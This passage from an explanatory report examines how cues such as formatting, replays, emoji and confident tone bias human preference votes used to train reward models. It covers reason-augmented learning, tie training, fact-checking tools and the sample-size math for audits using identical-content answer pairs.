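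People may still have had reasons for their original votes. The page showed only one answer, without its A or B label, so they had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had preferred. Some may have noticed the swap without reporting it, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. But the explanations people gave after an unnoticed swap were as long as the ones they gave for their real choices, and took as long to write. A developer cannot tell from a plausible reason whether it determined the vote.

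Accurate reasons can be very useful to a reward model. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* tests this in simulations, with computer-generated choices and reasons. A robot handles one of two cubes, and the correct choice is always the larger one. In each training task, the larger cube is also always the same color, so an ordinary reward model may learn to favor that color.

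The new method gives the model a reason, such as "the cube is larger". It converts the reason into a list of numbers, $\psi$, and the robot's behavior into another, $\phi$. It then finds the part of the behavior that lies in the direction of the reason:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi$$

Training encourages the model to explain each choice using only the direction of the stated reason. Fein and colleagues instead corrected for verbose answers by removing the direction of an unwanted cue.

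After the researchers swapped the colors, a reward model trained on two tasks without reasons identified the right choice 60% of the time when the robot had to pick up a cube. A model trained with reasons was right 82% of the time, or 78% when only a quarter of the training pairs had a reason. However, the method did not help on every task, and every simulated reason was true. Wu's results suggest that human reasons would often be less reliable.

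Wu suggests asking raters to state their criteria before they choose, which would prevent them from fitting the criteria to a choice already made. The experiment did not test this, and raters might still apply their stated criteria more generously to an answer they like.

### Allowing ties

As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, people sometimes answer survey questions without holding an opinion, and they may base their answers on whatever cue is at hand. A tie button lets such raters avoid picking a winner. But a cue can also make people think they see a difference. On Compar:IA, voters declared ties in 36.1% of votes when both answers were fresh, and a replay on one side lowered the tie rate by about 10 percentage points. A tie button can therefore reduce arbitrary votes, but it does not stop a strong cue from influencing the rest.

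Developers can also create ties themselves to teach a model to ignore a cue. They take two versions of an answer that differ only in the cue and label each version as the winner half of the time. If $m$ is the gap between the two versions' scores, the average training penalty is

$$-\tfrac12\left[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\right]$$

The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are 2 apart. Training therefore pushes the two scores together, most strongly when they are furthest apart.

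In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use this fact to choose which ties to include. In one experiment, they trained a small language model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. The safe answers usually had more emoji than the unsafe ones in the training data, but fewer in the test data. To make a tie, the researchers copied a safe answer and removed its emoji.

The model preferred the safe answer in 68.4% of test pairs when the researchers chose 500 ties for their large score gaps, compared with 59.3% when they chose 500 ties at random. Both conditions included ties, so the comparison does not measure the benefit of adding them. No human raters took part. The method also requires two equally good versions, which is easy to arrange when they differ in emoji but much harder when they differ in length.

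### Helping raters check facts

Raters who cannot tell which answer is right may judge by tone or appearance instead. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports an experiment that tested human annotators under three conditions. When annotators saw only the conversation and two answers, their work improved a reward model's benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had guidelines and a description of what mattered for each prompt, and 3.2 points when they could use search engines and language models.

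This suggests that good tools can improve labels much more than guidelines alone. But the annotators had both search engines and language models, so the experiment does not show which helped more. It also measured overall performance, not the influence of any particular cue. A language model could introduce bias by steering raters toward the flattering or heavily formatted answers that AI judges tend to prefer.

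Letting raters look things up may not be enough for them to catch errors. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to use Google or Wikipedia, but the workers still missed most errors in assertive answers. An operator could instead show the relevant source beside each claim, or pay raters for the time it takes to check, and then test whether confident wording wins fewer votes.

### An audit with identical answers

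An operator can measure how much a cue affects its own raters by mixing a few pairs of answers that have the same content into the ordinary comparisons. To study formatting, for example, it would pair an answer that has headings and bold text with a plain version in the same words. Each version would appear on the left in half of the comparisons. Raters would not know which pairs are tests, and the operator would keep those votes out of its leaderboard.

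If formatting has no effect, each version should win 50% of the decisive votes. Suppose the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55%, using the usual 5% significance threshold. The number of votes it needs is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.55\times0.45}}{0.55-0.50}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

A 55% win rate corresponds to a $\gamma$ of 0.20, or about 35 Elo points for a model that always has the cue when its rivals never do. Detecting larger effects takes far fewer votes. About 30 would be enough to detect a fall from 50% to 25%, which is roughly what happened to replayed answers on Compar:IA. Detecting the small advantage of coming first in Voice Showdown's spoken comparisons would take about 12,600 votes.

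These figures assume that every vote is independent. If the same person votes repeatedly, the votes are likely to resemble one another and provide less information. The operator must then multiply the total by the design effect,

$$1 + (n_r - 1)\rho$$

where $n_r$ is the number of votes per rater and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's votes. The table assumes a correlation of 0.1 for repeated votes.

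| Audit design | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|
| One vote per rater | 780 |
| Five votes per rater | 1,100 |
| Twenty votes per rater | 2,300 |
| Each version against the same third answer, one vote per rater | 3,100 |

The last design suits cues such as pace. It needs four times as many votes because the operator has to estimate two win rates and compare them. Ties raise the number of comparisons further. If 36% of votes are ties, getting 780 decisive votes takes about 1,220 comparisons, and ties are probably more common when the two answers have identical wording.

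Public leaderboards are well suited to such audits because most visitors vote only a few times. On Scale AI's text leaderboard, about 60% of participants had made three or fewer comparisons. Operators should also use many different prompts, since a cue can affect votes more on some prompts than on others. Reporting a separate result for each language requires about 780 votes per language.

Paid annotators who share a workplace may also share a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful or distressing work could change which answers raters prefer, for instance by making them favor immediate emotional support. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data from raters. In one of their illustrations, strain affects 20% of votes and makes people 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer,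 which shifts the overall preference by 3 points.

Shared working conditions could make annotators' votes correlated, which would reduce the information in a dataset. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the votes within each group have a correlation of 0.1, their votes carry about as much information as 48 independent votes. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among preference raters, but the example shows why an audit should include several annotation companies and not just many people from one.

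Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether votes change over a work session or after a rater has seen many distressing prompts. An operator could do this in the audit by recording the time of each vote, the rater's breaks and the topics of recent prompts. The audit would need about 3,100 independent votes, as in the comparison with a third answer, to detect a 5-point difference in a cue's appeal between the first and second halves of work sessions.

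If the cue is in the text, developers can reuse the audit pairs as ties when training the reward model. They should replace the raters' votes with randomly assigned winners, because a model trained on the original votes would learn the bias that the audit measured.
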